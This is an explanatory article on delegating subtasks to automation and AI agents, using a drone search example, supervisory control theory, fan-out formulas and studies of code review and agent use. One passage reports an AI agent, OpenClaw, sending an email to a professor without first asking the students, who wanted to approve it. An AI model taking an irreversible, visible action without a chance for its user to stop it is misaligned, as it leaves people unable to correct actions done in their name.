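# Delegating subtasks to automation and tracking them through reports

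## What it means to delegate a task to automation

Delegation to automation means giving an automated system a task and some authority over how to do it, while a person stays responsible for the outcome. An airline crew delegates when it enters a route for the flight computer to follow, as does a programmer who asks an AI agent to fix a bug and comes back an hour later for the result. Most of what researchers know about delegation comes from aviation and from the remote control of robots and unmanned vehicles, where one person often has to direct several machines at once.

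The *operator* is the person who hands over the task. The *agent* is the automated system that receives it and decides, within limits, how to carry it out. Automation is a broader term. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines it as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A thermostat fits that definition, but it decides almost nothing, so there is little to delegate to it. Similarly, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) normally uses "delegation" only for tasks more complex than the work of a software subroutine.

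### One search, three ways of working

A rescue coordinator has three camera drones to search a stretch of hill country for a missing walker. She has divided the area into six sectors and could run the search in at least three ways.

She could steer one drone along the slopes with a joystick and live video, but she has only one pair of hands, so the other two would have to hover or wait on the ground.

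She could let each drone propose its next waypoint, a point on the map to fly to, and approve the proposals one by one. All three drones can now fly at once. But if a thorough pass over one sector takes twenty waypoints, the whole search needs 120 approvals, and a drone hovers idle whenever she is slow to answer.

Or she could assign sectors, telling drone 1 to search sector 1, drone 2 to search sector 2, and so on. Each drone plans and flies its own track. It reports when it has covered the sector, when its camera picks up something that might be a person, or when it cannot go on. If all goes well, she gives six assignments, two per drone, and spends the rest of her time on the reports and the ground teams.

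The third way clearly requires fewer actions. But the aim should be to reduce *workload*, the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and mental capacity. The number of actions is only a rough measure of workload, because one hard decision can be more demanding than fifty easy approvals.

Delegating also changes what the coordinator knows. This knowledge is usually called *situation awareness*, and *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, gives the three levels of it that Mica Endsley distinguished: noticing the important cues, understanding the situation, and predicting what will happen next. For the coordinator, these might be that drone 2 is halfway through its sector, that a headwind has put it behind, and that its battery will run out before it finishes. When she steers one drone herself, she picks up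 much of this about that drone and almost nothing about the other two, whereas when she assigns sectors she depends on what the drones send her. Christopher Miller's *Delegation and transparency* (2014) argues that in most circumstances people cannot be aware of everything automation is doing, and why, if they are to reduce their mental workload at all.

### Supervisory control

Engineers called this kind of work *supervisory control* well before drones were common. A person directs and monitors automation that itself closes the detailed control loops. Closing a loop means repeatedly measuring a state, comparing it with the desired state, and correcting the difference. An autopilot does this many times a second to hold a drone's height in gusty air.

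Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to establish the idea. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes it as two loops, an inner one between a computer and the process it controls, and an outer one between the person and the computer. Sheridan then divides the computer into two parts. One communicates with the person in human-oriented language, and the other is located with the machine and handles the task, often separated from the first by distance, delay or limited bandwidth. In the search, the first part is the coordinator's map display, the second is the computer on board each drone, and a radio link that may fade behind a ridge connects them. The drone has to stay in the air when the link fades, so the fast inner loop must run entirely on board.

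Sheridan gives the supervisor six jobs: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring the execution, detecting when the task fails or finishes, intervening in an emergency or reprogramming, and learning from experience. His short essay *Automation* gives nearly the same list, with diagnosing problems as the fourth job. Only teaching consists of handing work over, and most of the other jobs come after it.

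The second and third ways of running the search are both supervisory control, since the autopilot flies the drone in both. Cummings and colleagues describe the operator as giving commands and receiving feedback intermittently, with the computer working in between. The two ways differ in how long the drone works alone, which is one leg of its track if it waits for approval and perhaps half an hour if it has a sector.

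### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale for grading delegation to automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale has ten *levels of automation*, and the machine does more of the task at each level. At level 7, for example, the automation acts on its own but must report to the user what it has done. At level 10, it needs no approval to act.

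Two arrangements in the middle of such scales are *management by consent*, in which the automation waits until the operator agrees, and *management by exception*, in which it goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. Cummings and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Patriot air-defence missile, which has a mode for each. Crews typically left it in the automatic mode, which used management by exception. They formally had the final decision, but only about fifteen seconds to reject a launch, which was too short to sort out false radar targets or tell friend from foe. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues report that problems in the automatic mode are believed to have caused the incidents.

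Another limit of a single number such as "Level 7" is that it specifies how the person and the machine relate but not what the machine is doing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four classes of function, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The coordinator's drones might point their cameras and fly their tracks without her help, need some help to tell whether a warm shape is a sheep or a person, and play no part in deciding whether to send a ground team. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can impose new coordination demands on the operator.

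Miller took the idea further, partly in work with Raja Parasuraman. They considered the four classes only a coarse sorting of tasks and thought a designer would do better to list the tasks themselves. A level of automation then becomes a pattern of which party has which task, and with what authority. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) builds this on a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks. Its example is "Overfly target", which means getting an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a target and taking images of it. The subtasks are getting airborne, flying to the target and photographing it. "Fly to Target" in turn includes "Fly to Waypoint", repeated as often as the route requires. An operator can order the top-level task and leave the rest to the automation, or order waypoints one at a time. The coordinator makes the same choice between "search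 sector 1" and "go to this point next".

Miller varies three aspects of delegation. *Abstraction* is how high the delegated task is in the hierarchy. *Aggregation* is how many resources the agent may use. *Authority* is the range of decisions the agent may make without asking, for which Miller proposes seven categories in place of Sheridan's ten levels. The right-hand column applies them to the search.

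| Authority | What the agent may do | Drone 1 in sector 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act, with no duty to report | Searches the sector and sends no word |
| Inform | Plan and act, then report its decisions and actions | Searches, then sends the track it flew |
| Override | Plan and act, and keep the operator informed; she may step in | Shows its track as it flies; she can turn it back |
| Approval | Plan, wait for approval, then act | Draws a track and holds until she accepts it |
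| Recommend | Propose a plan; the operator decides and chooses who carries it out | Draws a track that she may fly by hand |
| Monitor | Watch the operator's own planning and comment on it | Points out a gap in the track she drew |
| None | Nothing, which is the same as no delegation | She steers |

Miller cautions that in the Override category, a person may not be able to step in fast enough, and stepping in may make the system unstable. This caution fits the Patriot case.

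Authority can differ between parts of the same task. In Miller's example, a subordinate might need approval to get an aircraft airborne, have full authority to fly it to the target, and only be allowed to recommend how to photograph it. Policy sometimes determines the kind of authority, as when standing rules require a human to approve every weapon release. Technology can also determine it. If nobody can inspect individual flight-control commands, the automation has to handle those tasks with Full or Inform authority. Authority over resources can vary too. A drone might use its own battery freely but have to ask before taking the team's only spare.

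### What a delegation relationship requires

Miller borrowed his model from the way people delegate to one another. A supervisor sets the agenda, broadly or in detail, and leaves the subordinate some authority to decide exactly how to meet it. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on unmanned military vehicles, lists six requirements for such a relationship:

1. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the outcome, and keeps enough authority to match it.
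2. The supervisor can instruct the subordinate at several levels, in fine detail or with loose guidelines, as she sees fit.
3. The subordinate has substantial knowledge and ability in the domain. The more it has, the more she can hand over.
4. The supervisor knows what the subordinate can and cannot do. She does not task it beyond its abilities, and where she has doubts she instructs it more explicitly and oversees it more.
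5. The two share a language for tasks, goals and constraints that is easy to use and adapts to the time and situation.
6. The act of delegating sets a window of authority within which the subordinate may act. The window may be partial, but the greater the authority, the greater the reduction in the supervisor's workload.

Several of these requirements concern the operator's knowledge or the interface, so a capable drone is not enough to meet them. If the coordinator does not know that the cameras perform badly over wet bracken, the fourth requirement is not met, however well the drone flies. The fifth requirement led Miller to Playbook, a system of prepared task templates modelled on a sports team's plays.

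The sixth requirement is a condition, but it also predicts that delegating authority will reduce the operator's workload. Miller argues that every decision the agent takes is one the operator need not take, and that she gains nothing if she hands over no authority. This is a logical argument, and the 2005 paper that restates it adds no measurements. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Kaber, Endsley and Onal for the view that higher levels of automation generally mean lower workload, but they limit this to routine operations. They list lost situation awareness and the time and difficulty of diagnosing a failure and taking over by hand among the problems of too high a level. The prediction is therefore most likely to hold while the drones are working through their sectors without trouble. If drone 3 has had full authority, has sent no report for twenty minutes and then drops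 off the map, the coordinator has to reconstruct where it went and make all at once the decisions she had been spared.

### Subordinates and assistants

The agent described so far is subordinate to the operator. It works on the task she gives it and should not start another. Designers also build agents that work alongside the operator. Such an agent acts on its own initiative towards the purpose of the whole job, but only the human sets that purpose.

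The drone in sector 1 is a subordinate, whereas a program that monitored the coordinator's map and alerted her that she had left sector 5 unassigned for forty minutes would be an assistant. Nobody would have assigned it to check sector 5, so it would have to work from the overall aim of covering all six sectors. Miller's Monitor category comes close to this role, since the automation critiques a plan that the human is making.

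Subordinate agents take over tasks, which lets one person direct more vehicles. Assistant agents help that person with attention and judgement, and designers have proposed them partly to counter the mistakes that heavy automation makes more likely. One system can contain both kinds. An assistant that warned the coordinator about sector 5 would help her supervise, but it would also give her more to read.

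### The word in research on AI agents

Recent writing about agents built on large language models uses "delegation" in more than one sense. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task so that a system can act on a user's behalf, which is close to Miller's definition. The study adds that these agents have more discretion than earlier systems because they interpret vague instructions. It therefore examines whether agents use their authority as users expect, whereas earlier work mostly examined how much authority users hand over.

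Tomašev and colleagues define delegation more broadly, as a sequence of decisions about who does what that transfers responsibility and accountability along with authority. This conflicts with Miller's first requirement less than it first appears to, because Miller also gives the subordinate responsibility for performing the task, while leaving responsibility for the outcome with the supervisor. The drone has to search sector 1, but if it misses the walker there, the coordinator has to explain. Tomašev and colleagues also treat monitoring as part of the arrangement and say it may be continuous, periodic or triggered by events.

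The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines delegation more narrowly. Someone gives clear instructions upfront and the agent follows a predetermined set of tasks, as when an investor states a risk preference and an agent carries out the strategy. Watching the agent in real time, setting alert thresholds and correcting deviations belong to a separate category, supervision. By this definition, the coordinator delegates when she assigns sector 1 and supervises from then on, whereas by Miller's, the delegation lasts until the drone has searched the sector or reported that it cannot.

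## What supervision costs the operator

When the coordinator hands a sector to a drone, she gets back the time she would have spent flying it. She then has to spend some of that time instructing the drone, monitoring its progress, checking its pictures and fixing whatever went wrong. The time an operator spends on these tasks is the *supervision cost* of delegated work. Sometimes an operator who has to watch everything might as well do the job herself, which is a common objection to delegation. A little arithmetic shows when this is true.

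### Time saved on one task

For a single task, the operator's saving is:

Time saved = T − (S + M + V + pR)

T is the time the operator would need to do the task by hand. S is the time she spends instructing the agent, M the time monitoring it and V the time checking the result. R is the time she spends repairing a result that is not good enough, and p is the chance that a repair is needed, so pR is the average repair time per task over many such tasks. All times are minutes of her own time. The agent's working time counts only if she spends it watching.

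Suppose sector 4, the largest, would take the coordinator 60 minutes to search by joystick. A drone can search it on its own in 45 minutes. She needs 5 minutes beforehand to mark the boundary and set the height and camera, and 8 minutes afterwards to review the pictures and the map of covered ground. In 15 percent of such searches, the drone leaves a gap that takes her 40 minutes to fill by hand, which adds an average of 6 minutes per search. The table shows the effect of varying how much she monitors the drone.

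| How she monitors the 45-minute run | S | M | V | pR | Total cost | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four one-minute looks | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 23 | 37 |
| Watching throughout | 5 | 45 | 8 | 6 | 64 | −4 |
| Watching throughout, with less to check and repair | 5 | 45 | 2 | 3 | 55 | 5 |

The last row is fairer to close supervision than the second row. If the coordinator has watched the whole flight, she has seen most of the pictures, so the check might take 2 minutes. She would also notice a gap while the drone was still nearby, which might halve the repair time to 20 minutes. Even then, she saves only 5 minutes in the hour.

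With four looks, the delegated search of sector 4 takes 64 minutes, including the instructions, the flight, the check and the average repair. That is 4 minutes longer than flying by hand, but the operator gains because she is free for 41 of the 64 minutes.

Those free minutes matter once there are several sectors. If all six were like sector 4, flying them by hand would take her 360 minutes, while delegating them with four looks each would take her 138. Three drones flying two sectors each would spend only 90 minutes in the air, so her 138 minutes would determine how long the search took, and faster drones would not shorten it. If she watched every run in full, she would need 330 minutes and could use only one drone at a time.

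### When close supervision erases the saving

The coordinator saves time only if M is less than T − S − V − pR, which is 41 minutes in the example. Watching an entire run takes as long as the run itself, so full supervision saves no time when the agent needs nearly as long as the operator would. This is often the case with vehicles, because a drone flies at about the same speed whoever steers it.

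The objection fails if the run is short. If a drone could search sector 4 in 10 minutes, delegating the search would take 29 minutes of the coordinator's time even if she watched all of it, and would save her 31 minutes.

It also fails if she can follow the work much faster than she could do it. Suppose she asks a software agent to compile a briefing for the ground teams from weather records and old search reports, which would take her an hour. The agent takes 45 minutes, but she can read its complete log in 6. With the other costs unchanged, she sees every step and still saves 35 minutes. But she reads about a mistake only after the agent has made it, which matters little for a draft briefing and a great deal for a drone flying towards a power line.

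Operators sometimes delegate a task for reasons other than saving time. To look under an overhanging cliff, the coordinator could send a climber down on a rope, or send a drone and watch it every second. Even if the drone took more of her time than the climber would, she would have good reason to choose it, because nobody would have to hang over the edge. A drone with a thermal camera can also search at night, when she has no manual alternative to compare it with.

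Giving instructions can also take as much effort as delegation saves. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for long periods but accepts orders only as statements in formal logic. In many situations, writing the orders would take so much effort that the robot's independence would be irrelevant. They add that engineers who build an autonomous robot often keep reprogramming it to improve its performance, and they count this as interaction too. Counted this way, the time the robot works alone is only a small fraction of the time people spend on it.

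### When watching is worth its price

So far the repair time covers only the faults the coordinator finds, but she might miss one. If the camera fogs over halfway through sector 4 and nobody notices, the map shows the whole sector as searched when half of it was not.

Suppose the chance of such an undetected fault is 4 percent if she looks four times and 1 percent if she watches throughout. Watching takes her 55 minutes instead of 23 and lowers the chance by 3 percentage points. The extra 32 minutes are worthwhile if the fault would waste more than 32 ÷ 0.03, or about 1,070 minutes. A false all-clear that keeps ten searchers in the wrong sectors for two hours wastes 1,200 minutes of their time, not counting any harm to the walker, so in this case she should probably watch.

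She may have a quicker option, though. If the camera tends to fog when the drone climbs from a cold valley into sunlight, she could watch those ten minutes closely and keep the four looks for the rest. Suppose this takes 33 minutes in all and lowers the chance to 2 percent. Watching the whole flight would then take another 22 minutes to lower it by one more percentage point, which is worthwhile only if the fault would lose her more than 2,200 minutes. It makes sense to compare full supervision with the best partial supervision available, but the operator can do this only if she knows where the agent is likely to fail.

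These figures also take for granted that someone who has watched a screen for 45 minutes is still paying attention at the end.

### Measured review times for professional work

The drone's minutes are invented, but *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports similar quantities for office work. GDPval is an OpenAI test of how well AI models do tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and others in the same occupation judged the results without being told which came from a model. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, the professionals estimated that a task takes 404 minutes on average, and their peers checked the estimates. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average, according to logs of how long each grader spent on a task the first time.

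Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate what happens if an expert lets a model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the model's work is no better than a human's:

Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w is the win rate, the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to the human's. In the notation used for the drone, V is 109 minutes, p is 1 − w, and R is the full 404 minutes, with no time included for instruction or monitoring.

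GPT-5 won 39 percent of the time. It worked 90 times as fast as the professionals, but with review and rework included, using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast, taking about 360 minutes instead of 404. The older GPT-4o won 12.5 percent of the time, and using it slowed the expert to about 464 minutes. Because the model itself takes only a few minutes, the break-even win rate is close to the 109 minutes of review divided by the 404 minutes of unaided work, or 27 percent.

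A better model would win more often, but review time would still limit the speedup. If an expert spends 109 minutes checking each result, even a model that always won could make her at most about 3.7 times as fast.

Some of the assumptions make delegation look worse than it is. An expert would rarely throw away a result just because a colleague could have done slightly better. When other experts looked again at the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only work rated that badly, the chance of rework would fall from 61 to about 18 percent and the average time to about 185 minutes, less than half the time she would need alone. The graders were also comparing at least two pieces of work, which probably takes longer than checking one.

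Other assumptions make the estimated saving look larger. The tasks came with full instructions, and the estimate leaves out the time an expert would spend writing them. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 percent of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, although the experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. The true saving could therefore be larger or smaller than estimated. Even if the 109-minute review time were halved, it would still be much longer than the few minutes the model needs.

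### Several agents at once

An operator with several agents has to share her attention among them. Olsen and Goodrich describe how much of it each robot takes with two quantities. *Neglect time*, NT, is how long she can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time*, IT, is how long one interaction takes to get it working properly again. One robot then takes up a fraction IT ÷ (NT + IT) of her time, and the number of robots she can handle, the *fan-out*, is the inverse:

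Fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

If each drone flies a strip of its sector alone for 150 seconds and the coordinator then needs 30 seconds to check the strip and release the next one, the fan-out is 180 ÷ 30, or 6. If she approves each waypoint, with 20 seconds of flight between approvals and 15 seconds per approval, the fan-out is 35 ÷ 15, or about 2.3. If she steers by joystick, the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is 1.

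Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure it by putting a simulated robot at a random place, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. The result was consistently too high. On videotape, they saw operators redirect robots before the robots got stuck, and give them short, safe goals because the operators did not trust them to sort out small problems. If an operator watches a robot constantly, neglect time falls to zero and fan-out to 1, however capable the robot is.

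Olsen and Wood switched to *activity time*, how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, and divided that by the interaction time. This gives the same fan-out as the earlier version if the robot keeps working during the interaction, as a car does while its driver steers. If the robot stops and waits, the new version gives NT ÷ IT, which is one lower. With strips of 150 seconds, the coordinator would have five drones searching at any moment and a sixth hovering while she dealt with it.

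Too much attention can also worsen a robot's performance. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) had 13 people guide simulated robots through mazes of varying difficulty while a second task drew their attention away. They then calculated how well a robot would perform with different shares of the operator's time, and found that performance rose with attention up to a peak and then fell. An operator who keeps interacting with a robot past that peak loses time and gets a worse result. The formula for a single task, in which watching can only reduce faults, may therefore overstate the benefit of close supervision.

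A long neglect time is not a goal in itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that simply slowing the robot down lengthens it. A drone at half speed would take twice as long to fly its strip, so the coordinator could run more drones, but each would search half as much ground per minute.

### Why fan-out is an upper bound

Six drones that each need 30 seconds in every 180 would fill the coordinator's time, but only if each drone called just as she finished with the one before. Real drones call at irregular times, so some have to wait.

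Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

Fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If WT is zero, this is the same as the earlier formula. WT is the time a vehicle waits in a queue while the operator deals with another, plus the time it waits because she has not noticed that it needs attention. The vehicle also waits while she thinks about the problem and enters a command, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as interaction time. If each of the coordinator's drones waits an average of 20 seconds in the queue and 25 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out drops from 6 to 150 ÷ 75 + 1, or 3.

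To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission against air defences. Each person used one of four versions of a planning aid, which ranged from a plain table of times to management by exception, where the system armed or fired unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Everyone completed one session with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

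The unnoticed waits made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the predicted number of aircraft fell by 36 percent with the most automated planning aid and by as much as 67 percent with the others.

One of the middle versions marked upcoming periods when the operator would be overloaded and suggested schedule changes to reduce the workload. People using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft, and long queues formed in the harder session.

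Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred that people who did nothing while an aircraft needed help had not noticed the problem, but some of them may have been thinking. The general point does not depend on the exact percentages, because any waiting lowers the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell present even their own formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not as a prediction.

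The estimate of how many drones the coordinator can handle may also be too high for other reasons. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy for more than 70 percent of the time. If the coordinator stayed within that limit, they could handle only four drones with 150-second strips, even if no drone ever had to wait.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. With more robots, the operator has more to choose from and more situations to keep apart. If this raised the coordinator's interaction time from 30 seconds to 45, the fan-out would fall from 6 to 4.3.

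The formula is also meant for identical agents with independent tasks, but drones sharing a narrow valley have to avoid each other. The task may also need fewer drones than the formula gives. For example, if there are six sectors and each needs one drone, a seventh has nothing to do.

Such models can also underestimate operators. Crandall and colleagues used their measurements to predict how quickly 23 people would complete a search with three robots each. The predictions were adequate in most conditions, but in the most complex mazes, with the robots that needed the most attention, people did much better than predicted. Crandall and colleagues attributed this to coping strategies that broke the model's assumptions. Their model was different from the fan-out formula and more detailed, but the result is a reason to test a real operator before trusting a calculated limit.

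The limit also applies when all detailed control is automatic. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and gave only high-level instructions. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace of work was high or low.

### Review as a bottleneck in programming

Programmers who use AI agents face a similar queue. Their unit of work is the *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. An agent can write a pull request in minutes, but someone still has to check it. Often that person is a colleague of the programmer who delegated the work, so delegating saves the programmer time but adds V to the colleague's workload.

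*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the paper compares each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

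The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, although the more cautious estimate is that AI itself raised the number by about 50%. Because more people were also submitting code, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

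The reviewers did not do twice as much careful reviewing. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number that he or she approved without a word roughly doubled. The company handed much of the rest to other software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
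| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They went through no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to reviewers' limited capacity rather than to worse code.

In the formula's terms, the company kept its saving by cutting V, but the saving is real only if the chance of an undetected fault did not rise much. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. The review figures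 also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets, and something other than AI may have contributed to the trends.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than the rest to have been formally reviewed by a person other than the author. Within their company, He and colleagues found no such gap once they compared pull requests by the same author. But in the open-source projects, human comments per thousand lines fell to about the same level for both kinds of pull request. Reviewers seem to have less attention for all code, including code written by people.

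*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites larger numbers from Faros AI, a software vendor, which compared 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and review time rose by 91 percent. These figures add little to the more careful study by He and colleagues, because they come secondhand from a vendor and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in other ways.

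Developers disagree about human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that considers it the obstacle to the promised gains and another that wants people accountable and involved at every step. The software company StrongDM forbids human review in the instructions it gives its agents.

Both positions are too general, because the value of a review depends on the code. A ten-minute review that catches one serious fault in every 200 changes saves time overall if such a fault would waste more than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. That could easily happen with code that handles payments, but is unlikely with the wording of a help page. He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

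## Choosing a subtask and instructing the agent

The coordinator can use the time formula to work out whether handing over a subtask would save her time. The formula doesn't cover where one subtask should end and the next begin, or what happens if a drone does something nobody can undo, so she has to settle both before she gives any instruction.

### What makes a subtask suitable

A subtask is easier to delegate if it is *separable*, meaning that the agent's work and the rest of the work depend little on each other. Sectors on opposite sides of a hill are separable. Two sectors that share a narrow valley are less so, because the drones have to keep out of each other's way and might both skip the strip along the boundary. The coordinator can often fix this by moving the boundary, for example by putting the whole valley in one sector so that only one drone searches it.

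The agent also has to be good enough at the task in that day's conditions. Suppose the drone leaves a gap in 15 percent of ordinary searches but in 60 percent of searches over wet bracken. If each gap takes 40 minutes to repair, the average repair time per search rises from 6 minutes to 24, and the time saved on sector 4 falls from 37 minutes to 19.

How easily she can check a result depends on what it claims. She can check a photograph of a red jacket in seconds. A report from the same flight that nobody is in sector 4 takes far longer to check, because she has to make sure that the pictures cover all the ground and that the drone didn't miss anyone in them. She could therefore accept the drone's sightings as they arrive and ask a volunteer to recheck the pictures of the most likely gully.

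Stakes and reversibility are easy to confuse. The stakes are how much harm a mistake would do, and an action is reversible if someone can undo it before it does much harm. The order in which the drones search the sectors has high stakes, since the walker may be getting colder, but the coordinator can change the order at any time. If a drone carries a single pack with a blanket and a radio, dropping it in the wrong place is irreversible. Checking the search order late still helps, but the coordinator has to check the drop site before the drone releases the pack, so she might let the drone find a suitable spot and hover over it, and keep the release for herself.

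### How users vary delegation by task

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how people draw these lines with a general-purpose AI agent. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. The students knew chatbots well, but none had used OpenClaw or an agent like it. They worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5, including for their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

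| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

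The students wanted to approve the email significantly more than any other task, and all 20 complained that the agent had sent it without asking. They least wanted to approve the task with the highest stakes, checking an assignment before submission. In that task, the agent only picked out a file, which the student could open before submitting anything.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. They acknowledge that they cannot say which feature of the email mattered most, because it differed from the assignment check in several ways. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, so the email always came second, when the agent was still new to them. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing a draft, and the email might not have stood out if the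 agent had shown one.

The study calls the students' complaint *delegation regret*, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without permission. The evidence for this is a little mixed. The students rated the email's success at 3.70, the lowest of the five tasks, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. The task also called for sending the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. An operator who wants the agent to pause before an irreversible step should say so in the instruction.

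Pausing for the user's approval may be enough. The students' wish to give approval differed significantly between tasks, but the amount of supervision they thought necessary did not. They seem to have wanted one chance to stop the email, not to supervise the writing more closely.

### When the work does not divide cleanly

Some researchers doubt that work divides into separate parts that can be delegated. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) argues that automating a subtask changes the work around it, because people and machines then depend on each other in new ways. In the paper's example, a computer that used to list the options and wait for a person to request a choice now chooses without waiting. This makes the computer more autonomous and saves the person a request, but the person no longer sees the options and has lost a chance to influence the choice.

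The same could happen in the search. If drone 2 decides which of two gullies to search first, the coordinator has one fewer decision to make. But she had planned to send a ground team up the gully the drone would search second, and now she does not know which one that is.

Johnson and colleagues also separate hard dependencies from soft ones. In a hard dependency, one activity cannot go ahead without another, as when a drone may not take off until somebody approves. Soft dependencies are optional help, such as telling a colleague that one is running late or that it has started to rain. They observed that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies. Under a plain sector assignment, Drone 1 might record mist drifting towards sector 3, but nothing in its task would require it to tell anyone.

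One reply is that delegation need not divide the work at a single, fixed level. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, had already described a system in which the operator can hand over a whole task or give detailed orders for one branch of it. The coordinator could let drone 2 plan the sector but set the order of the gullies herself to suit the ground team.

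This works for dependencies that the coordinator can foresee, but not for the mist. For the foreseeable ones, the critics' own method is useful. Johnson and colleagues list what the person and the computer need from each other for each function. Before assigning sector 2, the coordinator could write down what the drone will need from her and what the ground team will need from the drone. A long list suggests that she has drawn the subtask's boundary in the wrong place, or that she should keep the subtask herself.

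The objection is supported by argument and a worked example, not an experiment, so it does not show how often clean division fails. The objection would seldom matter on open ground with six separate sectors. If drones and ground teams had to advance together up the same slope, dividing the work might require more coordination than it saved.

### Five ways to give an instruction

Once the coordinator has chosen a subtask, she can describe it in different ways. Miller distinguishes five and gives the agent a duty under each. The examples here come from the search.

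| The operator gives | Example | The agent's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, meaning a state to bring about | Have clear pictures of all of sector 1 | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| A plan, meaning a series of actions | Fly the eastern strip, then the gully, then the ridge | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Things to avoid | Keep away from the power line | Avoid them if possible, and report if not |
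| Things to include | Photograph the old sheepfold | Include them if possible, and report if not |
| A policy, meaning a ranking of what matters | A possible sighting matters more than even coverage | Choose whatever does best by that ranking |

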